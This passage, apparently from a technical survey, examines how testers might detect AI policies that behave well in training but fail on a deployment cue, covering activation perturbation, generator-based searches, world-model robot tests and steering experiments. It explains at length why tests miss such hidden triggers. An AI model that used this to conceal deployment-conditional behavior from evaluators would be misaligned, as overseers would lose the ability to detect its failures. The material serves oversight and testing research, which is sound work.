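The premise about competence rests on Christiano's argument that a skillful failure must use parts of the network that are already active during training. If he is right, testers need only redirect a skill the policy already uses, rather than teach it a harmful one.

Shah doubted this because he thought it assumed that the system would generalize poorly outside its training data. He had some sympathy with that assumption but was not confident in it, especially for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he was claiming only that the pressure to perform well in training is the sole source of a network's skill. Shah accepted this and explained that he had misread a sentence. Christiano calls the matter extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

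The warehouse robot learned to drive in training, and it uses that skill when it leaves the route. But the unit h is zero on every simulated image, and when a unit of this kind is zero on an image, training on that image does not adjust the constants into or out of it. So if the robot trained only on such images, its switch is left over from the network's random starting values. Such a switch can send the robot off its route, but to choose a destination the robot would need something that training had shaped. The clarified argument therefore gives the most support to tests for purposeful misbehavior, and much less to tests for accidents, which may depend on parts of the network that have never been active.

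The last premise concerns how far the activations must move. A change δ imitates the real image x′ perfectly if it equals f(x′) − f(x). If the allowed set contains this difference, and the action is equally bad in both scenes, the worst rating in the test is at least as bad as the rating of what the policy would do on x′. A much smaller change is often enough. A real floor changes thousands of activations because its lamps, people and goods are all different, but the testers have to imitate only the part of the change that controls the behavior.

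They do not know how far away that part lies, and the allowed set will also contain activation patterns that no real input can produce. Casper and colleagues point out that this is because a layer's possible outputs usually do not fill the whole space of activations. They think this gap gives the method its power, because the search can reach states that the developers' own inputs do not. The gap also causes false alarms. A search that finds no failures proves safety only if it is exhaustive and the allowed set contains every reachable activation, and the same condition applies to the enclosures that verifiers build.

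### Choosing the layer

Changing activations directly doesn't help at either end of the network. If the adversary changes the observation, this is ordinary adversarial testing, and the testers again have to forge camera noise or factor RSA-2048. Changing the motor commands tests nothing, because the adversary is then controlling the robot. Jermyn makes the same point about the output end, using a language model that should never write the word "kill". An adversary with access to the final layer can push the activations toward that word. He would forbid changes to the last few layers and hopes that other tools for inspecting networks can check those layers for anything suspicious.

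The change should come after the policy computes the deployment cue and before it selects an action. In the warehouse robot, this leaves d, the number just before the threshold, and h. In a network with dozens of layers, nobody knows which layers fall between those two points, and there may be very few.

Casper and colleagues tried the method at various layers, compared the results, and settled on a relatively early layer in their text models. They found the method sensitive to this choice. They could compare layers because they had known failures to measure against, some of which they had planted. A tester looking for an unknown failure has no such measure and can only try many layers and report what happens at each, and every additional layer adds another chance of a false alarm.

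### Holding the change, or changing the memory

Suppose the robot chooses a command ten times a second and drives at half a meter per second, so it covers 5 centimeters per step. If the testers change its activations for one step, it moves at most 5 centimeters off its route before the next, unmodified command steers it back. A judge who allows one meter of deviation will see nothing wrong. Even if the robot heads straight away from the route, the testers have to hold the change for more than 20 steps before it breaks the rule. Holding the change also imitates the warehouse better, since real camera noise is present in every image.

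Testers should normally use the same δ at every step. An adversary that can pick a new δ each time makes 200 separate choices in 20 seconds, and could use them to steer the robot along a harmful route itself. With a constant δ, it makes only one choice. If the robot still turns corners, avoids shelves and arrives somewhere, most of the skill must have come from the policy, which is a sign of what Christiano calls a malign failure. A robot that spins in place until it hits a rack has probably broken down.

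If a policy has memory, the testers can change the memory once and then let the policy run. Of these options, only this one can stand in for a long history, such as the six months of operation that the testers have no time to simulate. How long the change lasts depends on the network, which rewrites its memory at every step and may erase the change immediately.

Some evidence suggests that one change to a memory can matter for a long time. The *All Publications* page of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, lists an analysis of a network trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game in which many moves are irreversible. The network's internal state contains a plan that its later actions depend on and that predicts them about 50 steps ahead. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network may still revise a plan that early, so the timing of a change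 probably matters too. The finding is about a plan for solving puzzles and doesn't show whether a policy stores anything similar about being in deployment.

### How large a change to allow

With a limit of 0.05 on the change to h, the warehouse robot passes the test even though it will leave its route on the first day. Practically any robot fails if the limit is a million at a late layer. With a limit between these, the test may distinguish dangerous policies from harmless ones, but that depends on both the number the testers choose and how they measure the size of the change.

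A second invented robot leaves its route if its output, the sum of 100 activations minus a constant, is positive. The output is −1 in the simulator and never rises above −0.9 on the warehouse floor, so the robot is harmless. An adversary can still make it leave its route in the simulator by raising each of the 100 activations by slightly more than 0.01. For the original robot, h has to rise by 0.1. The table shows the size that a change must exceed for each robot under three common measures.

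| Measure of size | Robot with the hidden threshold | Harmless robot |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any one activation | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sum of all changes | 0.1 | 1 |
| Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under a limit of 0.05 on any one activation, the dangerous robot passes and the harmless one fails. A limit of 0.5 on the sum classifies both correctly, but the square-root measure cannot separate them. None of the three measures is best in general. The sum, for example, would be a poor measure if the dangerous robot's switch were spread over hundreds of activations.

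Real networks often resemble the harmless robot in this respect. Kumari and colleagues found that image classifiers that training had made resistant to altered inputs were still highly susceptible to small changes in their inner layers. So a policy can fail under a small δ because many slight changes to its activations add up, even if it has no behavior reserved for deployment.

Jermyn proposes that the Surgeon may change no more than about 10% of the activations in a layer, and none of them by an extreme amount. A commenter objected to the cap on each activation. An agent that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 might have one activation that is very large when the factors are present and very small otherwise. Under a small cap, the Surgeon could not change this activation enough and would have to adjust the many activations that feed into it. Finding the right combination might be as hard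 as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change, so that the Surgeon could make either one large modification or many small ones. This corresponds to the second row of the table.

Jermyn would rather derive the cap from the network's constants. If inputs and constants are around 1 in size, a network with L layers of N activations cannot produce values much above Nᴸ. For three layers of 100, that is a million, while the robot's h needs a value of only 0.1, so the cap excludes only extremely large values. He also mentions a tighter bound, the product of the largest eigenvalues of the layers' weight matrices. These eigenvalues measure how much each layer can stretch certain inputs, though for matrices in general, the largest singular value bounds the stretching. Either bound applies to every observation, including impossible ones, so it doesn't do much to identify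 the values the warehouse floor would produce.

The activations recorded during testing can mislead in the cases that matter, even though they look like a better guide. Casper and colleagues keep their modified activations between the lowest and highest values found across all neurons in the current batch of inputs, to avoid moving into irrelevant regions. A stricter tester might apply this rule to each activation separately. The robot's h is 0 on every simulated image, so the rule would hold it at 0 and forbid the one change that reveals the behavior. Casper and colleagues also tried a normalized measure of size, because activations vary on different scales, and found no clear difference in their results. But if a tester divided each change by the activation's usual spread, any change to h would count as infinitely large, because h's spread is 0.

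Casper and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way. Jermyn expects developers to find workable limits by experimenting on small agents, and he suggests that the limits are too loose if the Surgeon always wins. He also suggests weighing the size of a modification against the damage it does, an idea that adapts well to testing. Testers can look for the smallest change that produces a failure and compare it with the smallest change that makes a trusted policy fail, instead of fixing one limit. They need independent reasons to trust that policy, and its activations must vary on a scale similar to those of the policy being tested. The search must also not stall, because otherwise the smallest change it finds may be far larger than the smallest one that exists.

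## Experiments that search a generative model for situations where an agent fails

Perturbing a policy's activations can put it into a state that no observation would produce. Testers can avoid this by searching instead among images made by a second network, called a generator. The generator learns from images the agent has encountered, then turns a short list of numbers, the generator code, into a new image of the same kind.

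The generator makes the search much smaller. A grayscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values, and nearly all combinations of them look like static. The generator's input code may have only 100 numbers, and most codes should produce an image that resembles the game or road in the training images.

The search starts from a random code. The generator turns the code into an image, the unmodified policy processes the image, and a program measures a quantity the testers have chosen, such as the probability of a forbidden action. The program then uses the gradient to change the code in small steps that raise this quantity. Since the policy computes all its activations from a complete image, a failure is a false alarm only if the image could not occur in deployment. However, the search cannot find failures in images that the generator does not produce.

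### Atari games and a driving simulator

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) is an early study of this kind, covering 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. Its generator is a variational autoencoder, in which one half compresses a frame into a code, with some random variation, and the other half turns the code back into a frame. The researchers trained it for about four hours on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, with some random actions mixed in for variety.

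An ordinary autoencoder keeps the average pixel error low, so it can ignore the ball in the game Pong, which covers only a few pixels. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weight the error at each pixel by how strongly the policy's output responds to that pixel. If sᵢ is pixel i and π the policy's output, the weight is

|∂π/∂sᵢ| / Σⱼ |∂π/∂sⱼ|.

This is the attentive loss. A second training term penalizes the generator if the agent's output on the reconstructed frame differs from its output on the original. A third term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, and the later search also penalizes codes that leave this region.

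Agents played using only reconstructed frames, as a check on the generator. The Pong agent scored 14 on the original frames, −8 with an ordinary autoencoder and 14 with the full method. But in Q\*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the full method. An agent's mistake on a generated Q\*bert frame may therefore result from a flaw in the frame rather than in the agent.

Most of the Atari agents estimate a value for each available action, meaning the future score they expect after taking it. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which a particular action has a high value, in which even the best action has a low value, in which even the worst has a high value, or in which the best and worst are far apart. A gradient search works better with a smooth version of "the best value", so they use

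Σ qᵢ e^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ),

where the qᵢ are the values of the actions and β sets how sharply the formula favors the highest. For values of 3, 0 and −2 and a β of 1, it gives about 2.83.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. The researchers searched for frames in which the agent assigned a high value to a given action. Whichever action they searched for, many of the resulting frames showed an almost empty oxygen meter. Only moving up makes sense when oxygen is that low, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface. When they ran it in the game, it died mainly from suffocation. They acknowledge that looking through the 10,000 training frames would have revealed the same flaw, but reviewing a handful of generated images was much quicker.

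The driving agent's task was to go fast without swerving or hitting pedestrians. A search for frames that made it brake mostly produced images of cars and people, but some showed empty roads, which revealed that the agent sometimes braked needlessly.

In another driving experiment, pedestrians crossed carefully throughout training. The researchers then searched for situations in which the agent expected a low return. The search found situations with other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none with a car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent did not treat pedestrians as a danger, so they built a second environment in which people crossed while looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over.

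This is their most relevant result for behavior that appears only in deployment, but the search did not produce the failure itself. The researchers inferred it from the scenes that were missing, which could have another explanation. The generator had learned from an environment where people rarely stepped in front of a moving car, so it might have left out such scenes even for a careful agent. Running the search with the same generator on an agent that had learned to avoid distracted pedestrians would help separate the two explanations. Another limitation is that the researchers confirmed the failure in an environment they could build.

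Searching for situations that the agent itself rates as low in value can miss some failures. An agent that does not count hitting a person as a loss will not give that situation a low value, and an agent with a goal of its own may give its worst behavior a high value. Testers looking for malign failures should search for an action they forbid rather than rely on the agent's own estimate.

Rupprecht and colleagues also measured how new the generated images were. In 73% of samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the closest training frame. These samples were not simple copies, but an image that only moved the familiar submarine and enemies to new positions would also score well on this measure.

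### Holes in the code space

The codes of training images usually fill only parts of the code space. The generator has not been trained on codes from the gaps, which researchers call holes, so the images it produces from them are often unrealistic. A search that follows a gradient can easily end up in a hole.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried to reduce this problem while showing people how an Atari frame would have to change for an agent to choose a different action. Their method compresses 256 of the agent's activations near the output into 128 numbers, using an autoencoder designed to keep similar states close together and leave fewer holes. It then searches for a nearby point where the agent's last layer would favor the other action.

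A generator produces an image from the new action probabilities and a 16-number summary of the original frame. During training, another network predicts the agent's action probabilities from the summary alone, and training penalizes summaries that make this prediction accurate. The generator therefore has to get information about the action from the probabilities.

The method is a hybrid because it searches a compressed version of the agent's activations, then uses the generator to turn the result into an image. The procedure does not require the agent to choose the new action when it receives the finished image, so the image is weaker evidence than one from Rupprecht's search. Holes also remained a problem. One Seaquest image contained two submarines, although no training frame did.

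Thirty people without expertise in machine learning rated the realism of images from Space Invaders on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the real and generated frames, but a test with 30 raters does not show that the two are equally convincing.

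In a second study, participants had to pick out a flawed Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and people could not reliably identify it by watching it play. Of the 30 participants who used the generated images, 17 identified it before seeing them and 27 did afterwards. None of the 30 named the specific flaw before seeing the images, but 60% did afterwards. Another 30 participants saw real frames retrieved from 25 million steps of play. In that group, the number of correct answers fell from 19 to 14, a drop that could be due to chance. The retrieved frames were realistic but often looked very different from the situation in question.

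So an imperfect image close to the right situation can be more useful than a real image of a different situation. The comparison slightly favors the generated images, though, because the researchers used a stronger setting for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see. The flaw was also present throughout every game, so the study does not test whether such images would expose behavior that appears only after a trigger.

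### Searching for whole episodes

Some later work searches for the starting conditions of an episode and uses a simulator to produce the rest. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the braking controller of a simulated car that meets an obstacle. They varied the car's initial speed and the friction, size and position of a patch on the road. They fitted a probability distribution to the conditions under which the controller had failed during training, drew new conditions from it, and ran each in the simulator.

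Over ten failures, this took an average of 6 episodes per failure, compared with 30,298 for random draws. Random testing for 15,000 episodes, the length of training, could easily have found no failures. Every reported failure happened in the simulator, so the generator could not add false alarms. But the method needs past failures to learn from, and a trigger that never appeared in training has caused none. Vardhan and Sztipanovits also deliberately confine the search to the training distribution, because they consider it unfair to expect a model to work outside it.

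Researchers test driving policies with generative models that produce the movements of other vehicles. The model in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) encodes a road map and the vehicles' past movements, then steers one vehicle toward a collision with the car under test while the others drive normally. A filter keeps the physically feasible results. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead guides the generator with records of real crashes and uses the same fixed set of scenarios for every driving policy. This makes comparisons between policies fair, but the scenarios are not chosen to expose the weaknesses of a particular policy.

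The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the central challenge as balancing criticality (exposing failures) with validity (staying within what could actually happen). If a truck swerves across three lanes at the last moment, almost any policy will crash, so the test reveals little about the particular policy being tested. Filtering out physically impossible scenarios does not solve this, because the truck's swerve may be physically possible and still never occur.

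Searching these traffic models could reveal a trigger in how other vehicles move, but not one in camera noise, because the models produce paths, not camera images.

Some tests of robots use learned world models. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind adapted a video generator to serve as the world model for a robot with two arms and four cameras. The policy chooses actions based on the predicted images, and the world model uses those actions to predict the next images.

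To create unfamiliar scenes, the team gives an image editor a real photograph and a written instruction, such as to add a toy or replace an object. Another model generates the remaining camera views. This is a practical version of relaxed search because a tester starts with a description and gets observations the policy can run on.

The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as it could. For its best policy, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across several kinds of change. The world model ranked the changes by difficulty almost correctly, but its predicted success rates were too low overall. The team also generated scenes with hazards such as knives or hot objects, found potentially unsafe behavior in the predicted videos, and reproduced examples of it on the real robot. The project used more than 1,600 real trials, which is far better evidence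 than the early Atari work had, although the 0.86 correlation is based on only a few conditions.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicts a policy's success rate under altered conditions without running the episode. It edits only images from the start of an episode and compares the policy's activations on them with its activations on ordinary images. If 40% of the edited images produce unusual activations, the predicted success rate is 60%. In more than 500 real trials under twelve altered conditions, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. The method correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would lower success far more than having a person stand nearby. The table change cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%.

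This measures how unfamiliar a scene is to the policy, not what the policy does in it. It works if unfamiliar scenes lead to clumsy failures. It would miss a policy that competently does the wrong thing in a scene similar to those it was trained on.

### How well predicted failures match real ones

A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly but get the causes of its failures wrong. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in seven world models and in a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot. They recorded whether each run failed, what kind of mistake caused the failure, and at what stage of the task it happened. They also ran the simulator a second time to measure how much its results vary by chance.

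| Agreement with the simulator | Best world model | Second simulator run |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Correlation of the stages at which policies fail | 0.095 | 0.903 |
| Average error in the frequency of each type of failure | 15.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Correct direction of change when an object's position changes | 68.5% | 100% |
| Correct direction of change when an object turns | 59.0% | 95% |
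| Correct direction of change when an object's size changes | 75.8% | 100% |

No world model was best in every row. The last three rows come from 60 pairs of similar scenes, chosen because a policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points between them. The world models underestimated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one example, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 points.

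This matters for conditional behavior because the world models smoothed out sharp changes, even though those changes depended on something as visible as a bottle's angle.

One cause is that many world models learn mostly from successful runs. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the movements in successful demonstrations, carried out the altered versions, and recorded which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a world model with additional training on standard data rated 80% of the failures as likely successes. Training on altered movements with known outcomes reduced that figure to 30%, but the share of successful movements that the model rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On a real robot arm, the number of failures that the model predicted as successes fell from 27 to 10 out of 30. There was almost no improvement on a separate set of longer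 simulated tasks.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. It presents realistic-looking failures generated by a world model whose final training used only successes. These examples show that such a model can produce failures, but not that it produces them after the actions that would really cause them, which is what Xu and colleagues measured.

Other recent studies report much better results. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 across six policies and 540 runs. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, largely by correcting a tendency to show failed grasps as successful. But in both studies, the world model predicted the outcome of a sequence of actions that the policy had already chosen. The policy never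 responded to a generated image, so these figures don't measure whether generated images would trigger its hidden behavior.

### The cue may be missing from the generator

A generator trained only on data from the warehouse robot's simulator, like a world model trained on the same data, is unlikely to produce images in which the noise measure d reaches 0.9, the value at which the robot leaves its route. Autoencoders tend to blur fine detail, so the generator's images may have an even lower d than the simulator's.

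Neither the attentive loss nor the term that compares the agent's outputs helps. The attentive loss is meant to preserve the details that matter to the agent, but the hidden unit h stays at zero on simulator images, so the loss gives the noise no weight. The agent's output also stays the same, and the search has no gradient to follow toward realistic noise. The generator therefore learns to preserve what affects the agent in tests, which so far has not included the deployment cue.

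One reply is to train the generator on recordings from deployment, which nobody has to label and which can be collected without knowing what the trigger is. For example, once the warehouse opens, an employee could push a cart carrying the robot's camera through the aisles for a week. On those images h is above zero, so the noise affects the output and the attentive loss gives it weight.

But with these recordings, the testers may not need a generator. They can run the policy on the recorded images, and the first one will make this robot's output positive. A generator becomes useful if the trigger combines features that never appear together in the recordings. For example, if the trigger is real noise in an empty aisle and the cart passed only through busy aisles, running the policy on the recordings won't reveal the failure. A generator trained on both the recordings and simulator images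 could produce an empty aisle with real noise.

The generator might also learn real and simulated images as separate regions of the code space, with a hole between them. Olson and colleagues used a technique to remove information about actions from their 16-number summary. Developers could use the same technique to remove information about whether an image is real or simulated, and give the generator that information separately. They could then keep an aisle fixed, switch its noise from simulated to real, and see whether the robot's action changes.

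Recordings still cover only what happened while the camera was running, so a week of warehouse footage cannot show the year 2030 or the factors of RSA-2048. Generated images may also contain cues that distinguish them from real ones. The Gemini Robotics Team's robot tests started from edited photographs taken by a real camera, which helps, but the video generator recreated every image after the first. If the generator's noise gave a d of 0.7, the warehouse robot would keep to its route throughout the video but leave the route on the real floor.

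A generated episode can still show things that a single frame can't. Rupprecht's driving agent received four or eight frames at a time, and Olson's generator produced only the latest of the four frames its agent used. Both tests end with one choice of action, so the tester doesn't learn whether the agent would correct a wrong move or continue skillfully toward the wrong goal. A single frame also doesn't show whether the agent's own actions could lead to the situation it depicts.

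Testers can use an episode to answer these questions if the world model stays accurate, but each predicted image depends on earlier ones, so errors can build up. The Gemini Robotics Team's videos lasted eight seconds, which is long enough for the warehouse robot to break the one-meter rule but far too short for it to accumulate six months of memory.

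## Experiments that change the internals of game-playing, control and robot agents

A tester can change a policy's activations without the images of the deployment cue that a generator needs. Researchers have made such changes in agents that solve mazes, play chess and football, and move robot arms. Most wanted to understand or improve the agent rather than test it for behavior that appears only in deployment. Their results are still relevant to such tests, which work only if changing the activations can bring out a coherent behavior instead of just breaking the agent.

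### A maze network with two goals

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. In every training maze, the cheese was somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes fetches it and sometimes ignores it and goes to the top-right corner instead. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. It is a small, harmless example of what Christiano calls a malign failure, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal.

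Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first looked for what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these runs. A statistical model that used only three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to fetch the cheese when it lay close to the corner and to the square where the routes split.

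About halfway through, the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose activations were positive where the cheese was.

To check that these channels affect the agent through the position of the cheese, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' values with those recorded in another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent. Over 200 mazes, the most probable action at the separating square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's position,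 but they also carry something else.

As a control, the researchers replaced 11 other randomly chosen channels. They measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position differed. The difference is small, and Mini and colleagues consider it somewhat weaker than they would expect from their hypothesis. Averaging over all squares may hide the effect, because on most squares there is only one sensible way to go.

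The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one tracking channel to +5.5, at the grid position that corresponded to a square of their choice. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the farther the chosen square was from the route between the agent's starting point and the top-right corner.

They did not measure this as a simple success rate. For a direct path of n steps, they multiplied the probabilities the agent gave to the n correct actions and took the nth root:

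(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n).

Averaged over all the squares of 13 by 13 mazes, this score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at these rates, an agent would rarely complete a ten-step path without a detour. It would do so 1.3% of the time if it took each correct step with probability 0.647, and 2.6% of the time with probability 0.695, although it might still arrive by a less direct route.

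Putting real cheese on the chosen square redirected the agent better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. A tester who edits only the known parts of a mechanism could therefore miss behavior that the real observation would trigger, because the edit can have a weaker effect.

In another method, they recorded the activations for a maze with the cheese and for the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set from the first. This difference, f(x′) − f(x), perfectly imitates a change of observation. Subtracting this "cheese vector" in 100 mazes made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and usually had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. The vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely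 to go for the cheese.

A vector for the corner showed the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the agent toward the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. A tester who only added the first vector, or only subtracted the second, would have concluded that the vector had no effect.

After the cheese vector is removed, the agent still runs skillfully to the corner. A tester with only the training mazes could in principle have discovered the second goal this way. In this game, however, the tester could just as easily delete the cheese from the image, and Langosco and colleagues had already revealed the problem by moving the cheese. The experiment shows that an internal change can switch this agent between goals, but testers can observe both goals without such a change.

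### Changing a plan in Sokoban

FAR.AI analyzed a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that its internal state contains a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing such a plan changes how the agent plays the rest of a level.

The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times before each move. Because the memory has the same layout as the board, the researchers could look up what it held about any square.

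They read the plan with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each possible answer. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The possible answers for both were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers came from the agent's play in 3,000 levels. The probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed these future moves itself.

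To change the agent's plan, Bush and colleagues took a probe's weights for the answer they wanted and added them to the agent's memory at the relevant square. They did this in 400 specially built levels, each with a short route and a long one. In half the levels, the agent walked one of these routes to reach the boxes, and in the other half, it pushed a box along one of them to its target. Without this change, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

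For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Long path, trained probes | Long path, random weights | Long box route, trained probes | Long box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Because many moves in Sokoban cannot be undone, an agent that solves the puzzle by an unusual route is still playing competently. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the probes also found the long route in the agent's memory four steps into the level. This supports one of the four premises behind activation tests, that changing a policy's internals can redirect a skill it already has.

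The random weights sent the agent the long way round surprisingly often. For the agent's own path, the results varied by 33 to 38 percentage points (one standard deviation) across five sets of random weights, so at least one set must have sent it the long way in most levels. This is probably because the random weights were applied to the same carefully chosen squares. Almost any disturbance along the short path may put the agent off it, leaving only the long one. An agent can therefore abandon its usual route after an internal change without responding to what the change was supposed to mean.

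The experiment doesn't show that a single change to a memory lasts. Bush and colleagues added the "never" weights again at every step and kept adding the direction until the agent or the box had made the move. Like the network that FAR.AI studied, this one improves its plan over the first few steps, so it might well have corrected a single early change.

### A lunar lander pushed toward failure

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024) studied policies that control the engines of a simulated spacecraft landing on the moon. They changed the spacecraft's actions, without editing any activations directly, to move a policy's activations toward a region associated with failure. This turned successful landings into failures, which looks like a much more dramatic result.

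They first looked for two episodes that began with similar activations in the policy's last hidden layer but ended differently. They took a later set of activations from one episode as a target. Starting from a moment in the other episode, a program then calculated a series of engine commands that would bring the spacecraft into a state where the policy's activations came close to the target. In their notation, the program minimizes

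‖B − π_L(x_T)‖,

where B is the target, x_T is the state of the spacecraft after the last command, and π_L is the part of the policy that turns a state into activations. The researchers used the method to rescue two failed episodes and to spoil two successful ones. A safe landing adds 100 points to the total reward, a crash subtracts 100, and an episode counts as solved at 200.

| Episode | Reward with the policy in control | Reward with the calculated commands |
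|---|---|---|
| First policy, falls without firing its main engine | −115 | +241 |
| Second policy, hovers and never lands | −58 | +228 |
| First policy, lands | +245 | −116 |
| Second policy, lands | +233 | −79 |

The drops in the last two rows are weak evidence about the policies. Controlling the engines is enough to crash a spacecraft even if its policy is good, and Remman and colleagues report no comparison with random commands or with commands that ignore the activations. Each row is also a single episode. The last row is more interesting because the spacecraft did not crash. The policy got stuck in much the same cycle as in the episode that had failed without intervention, which suggests that the commands had brought the spacecraft to a state that the policy handles badly.

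The method has a clear advantage over editing activations for a tester, because the spacecraft reaches every state by firing its engines in the simulator, so an observation can produce every activation pattern along the way. But the tester needs a target, and Remman and colleagues took theirs from an episode that had already failed. The method is also limited to what the simulator can produce. If no simulated image has realistic noise, no sequence of wheel commands would bring the warehouse robot's noise measure d to 0.95.

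### Why comparing examples can fail

Many methods decide how to change an agent's activations by comparing activations from runs that show a behavior with those from runs that don't. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) found that such methods can fail even in a tiny grid where an agent walks from a start square to a goal by an upper or a lower route. Training rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal, and the trained agent took the upper route 43% of the time. The researchers then tried to make it prefer one route by changing its activations.

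The researchers compared three existing methods with their own method (PGS), random changes, and fine-tuning, which retrains the policy's weights. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the first existing method, subtracts the average activations in unwanted runs from those in wanted runs and adds the difference to the policy's activations. COAST keeps the directions in which activations vary during wanted runs and suppresses those typical of unwanted runs. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart and changes the activations by following its gradient.

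| Method | Upper route, when wanted | Lower route, when wanted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 43% | 57% |
| Random change | 45% | 57% |
| CAA | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| PGS | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

The existing methods did little or no better than a random change. The policy has no memory, so at the square where the routes separate, it computes the same activations whichever way it then goes, and the difference between the two kinds of run is zero. The activations differ only once the agent is on one route or the other. The methods therefore capture the effect of being on the upper route, which has no influence on the decision to take it.

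Policy Gradient Steering instead calculates how the activations would have to change to make each chosen action more probable. It then averages these changes, weighted by how well things turned out:

v = the average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a given o).

Here G is the total score after action a, b is a baseline such as the average score, and ∇ₕ log π(a given o) is the direction to move the activations to make action a more probable on observation o.

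Suppose a single activation sets the odds of going up, and the agent goes up with probability 0.43. The gradient is then 0.57 for going up and −0.43 for going down. If going up scores +1 and going down −1, multiplying each gradient by its score and averaging over one run of each gives (0.57 + 0.43)/2 = 0.5. The method therefore raises the activation, even though the activation had the same value in both runs. In the experiment, one demonstration of each route was enough to make the agent take the upper route 82% of the time.

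The contrastive methods have a different problem with a deployment cue: it changes the activations before the robot chooses an action, but the testers have no real image to compare with a simulated one. Policy Gradient Steering doesn't solve this, because it learns from actions that the policy takes. If the warehouse robot keeps to its route in every simulated run and every run gets the same score, G − b is always zero, and so is v. The gridworld agent, by contrast, already took each route about half the time. The activation test described earlier doesn't have this limit, because the judge can rate an action that the policy has never taken.

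Poupart and colleagues also have an unusual way of deciding how large a change should be. They limit its effect on the policy's action probabilities instead of its size in activations. If ε is the permitted effect, they multiply v by

α = √(2ε/c),

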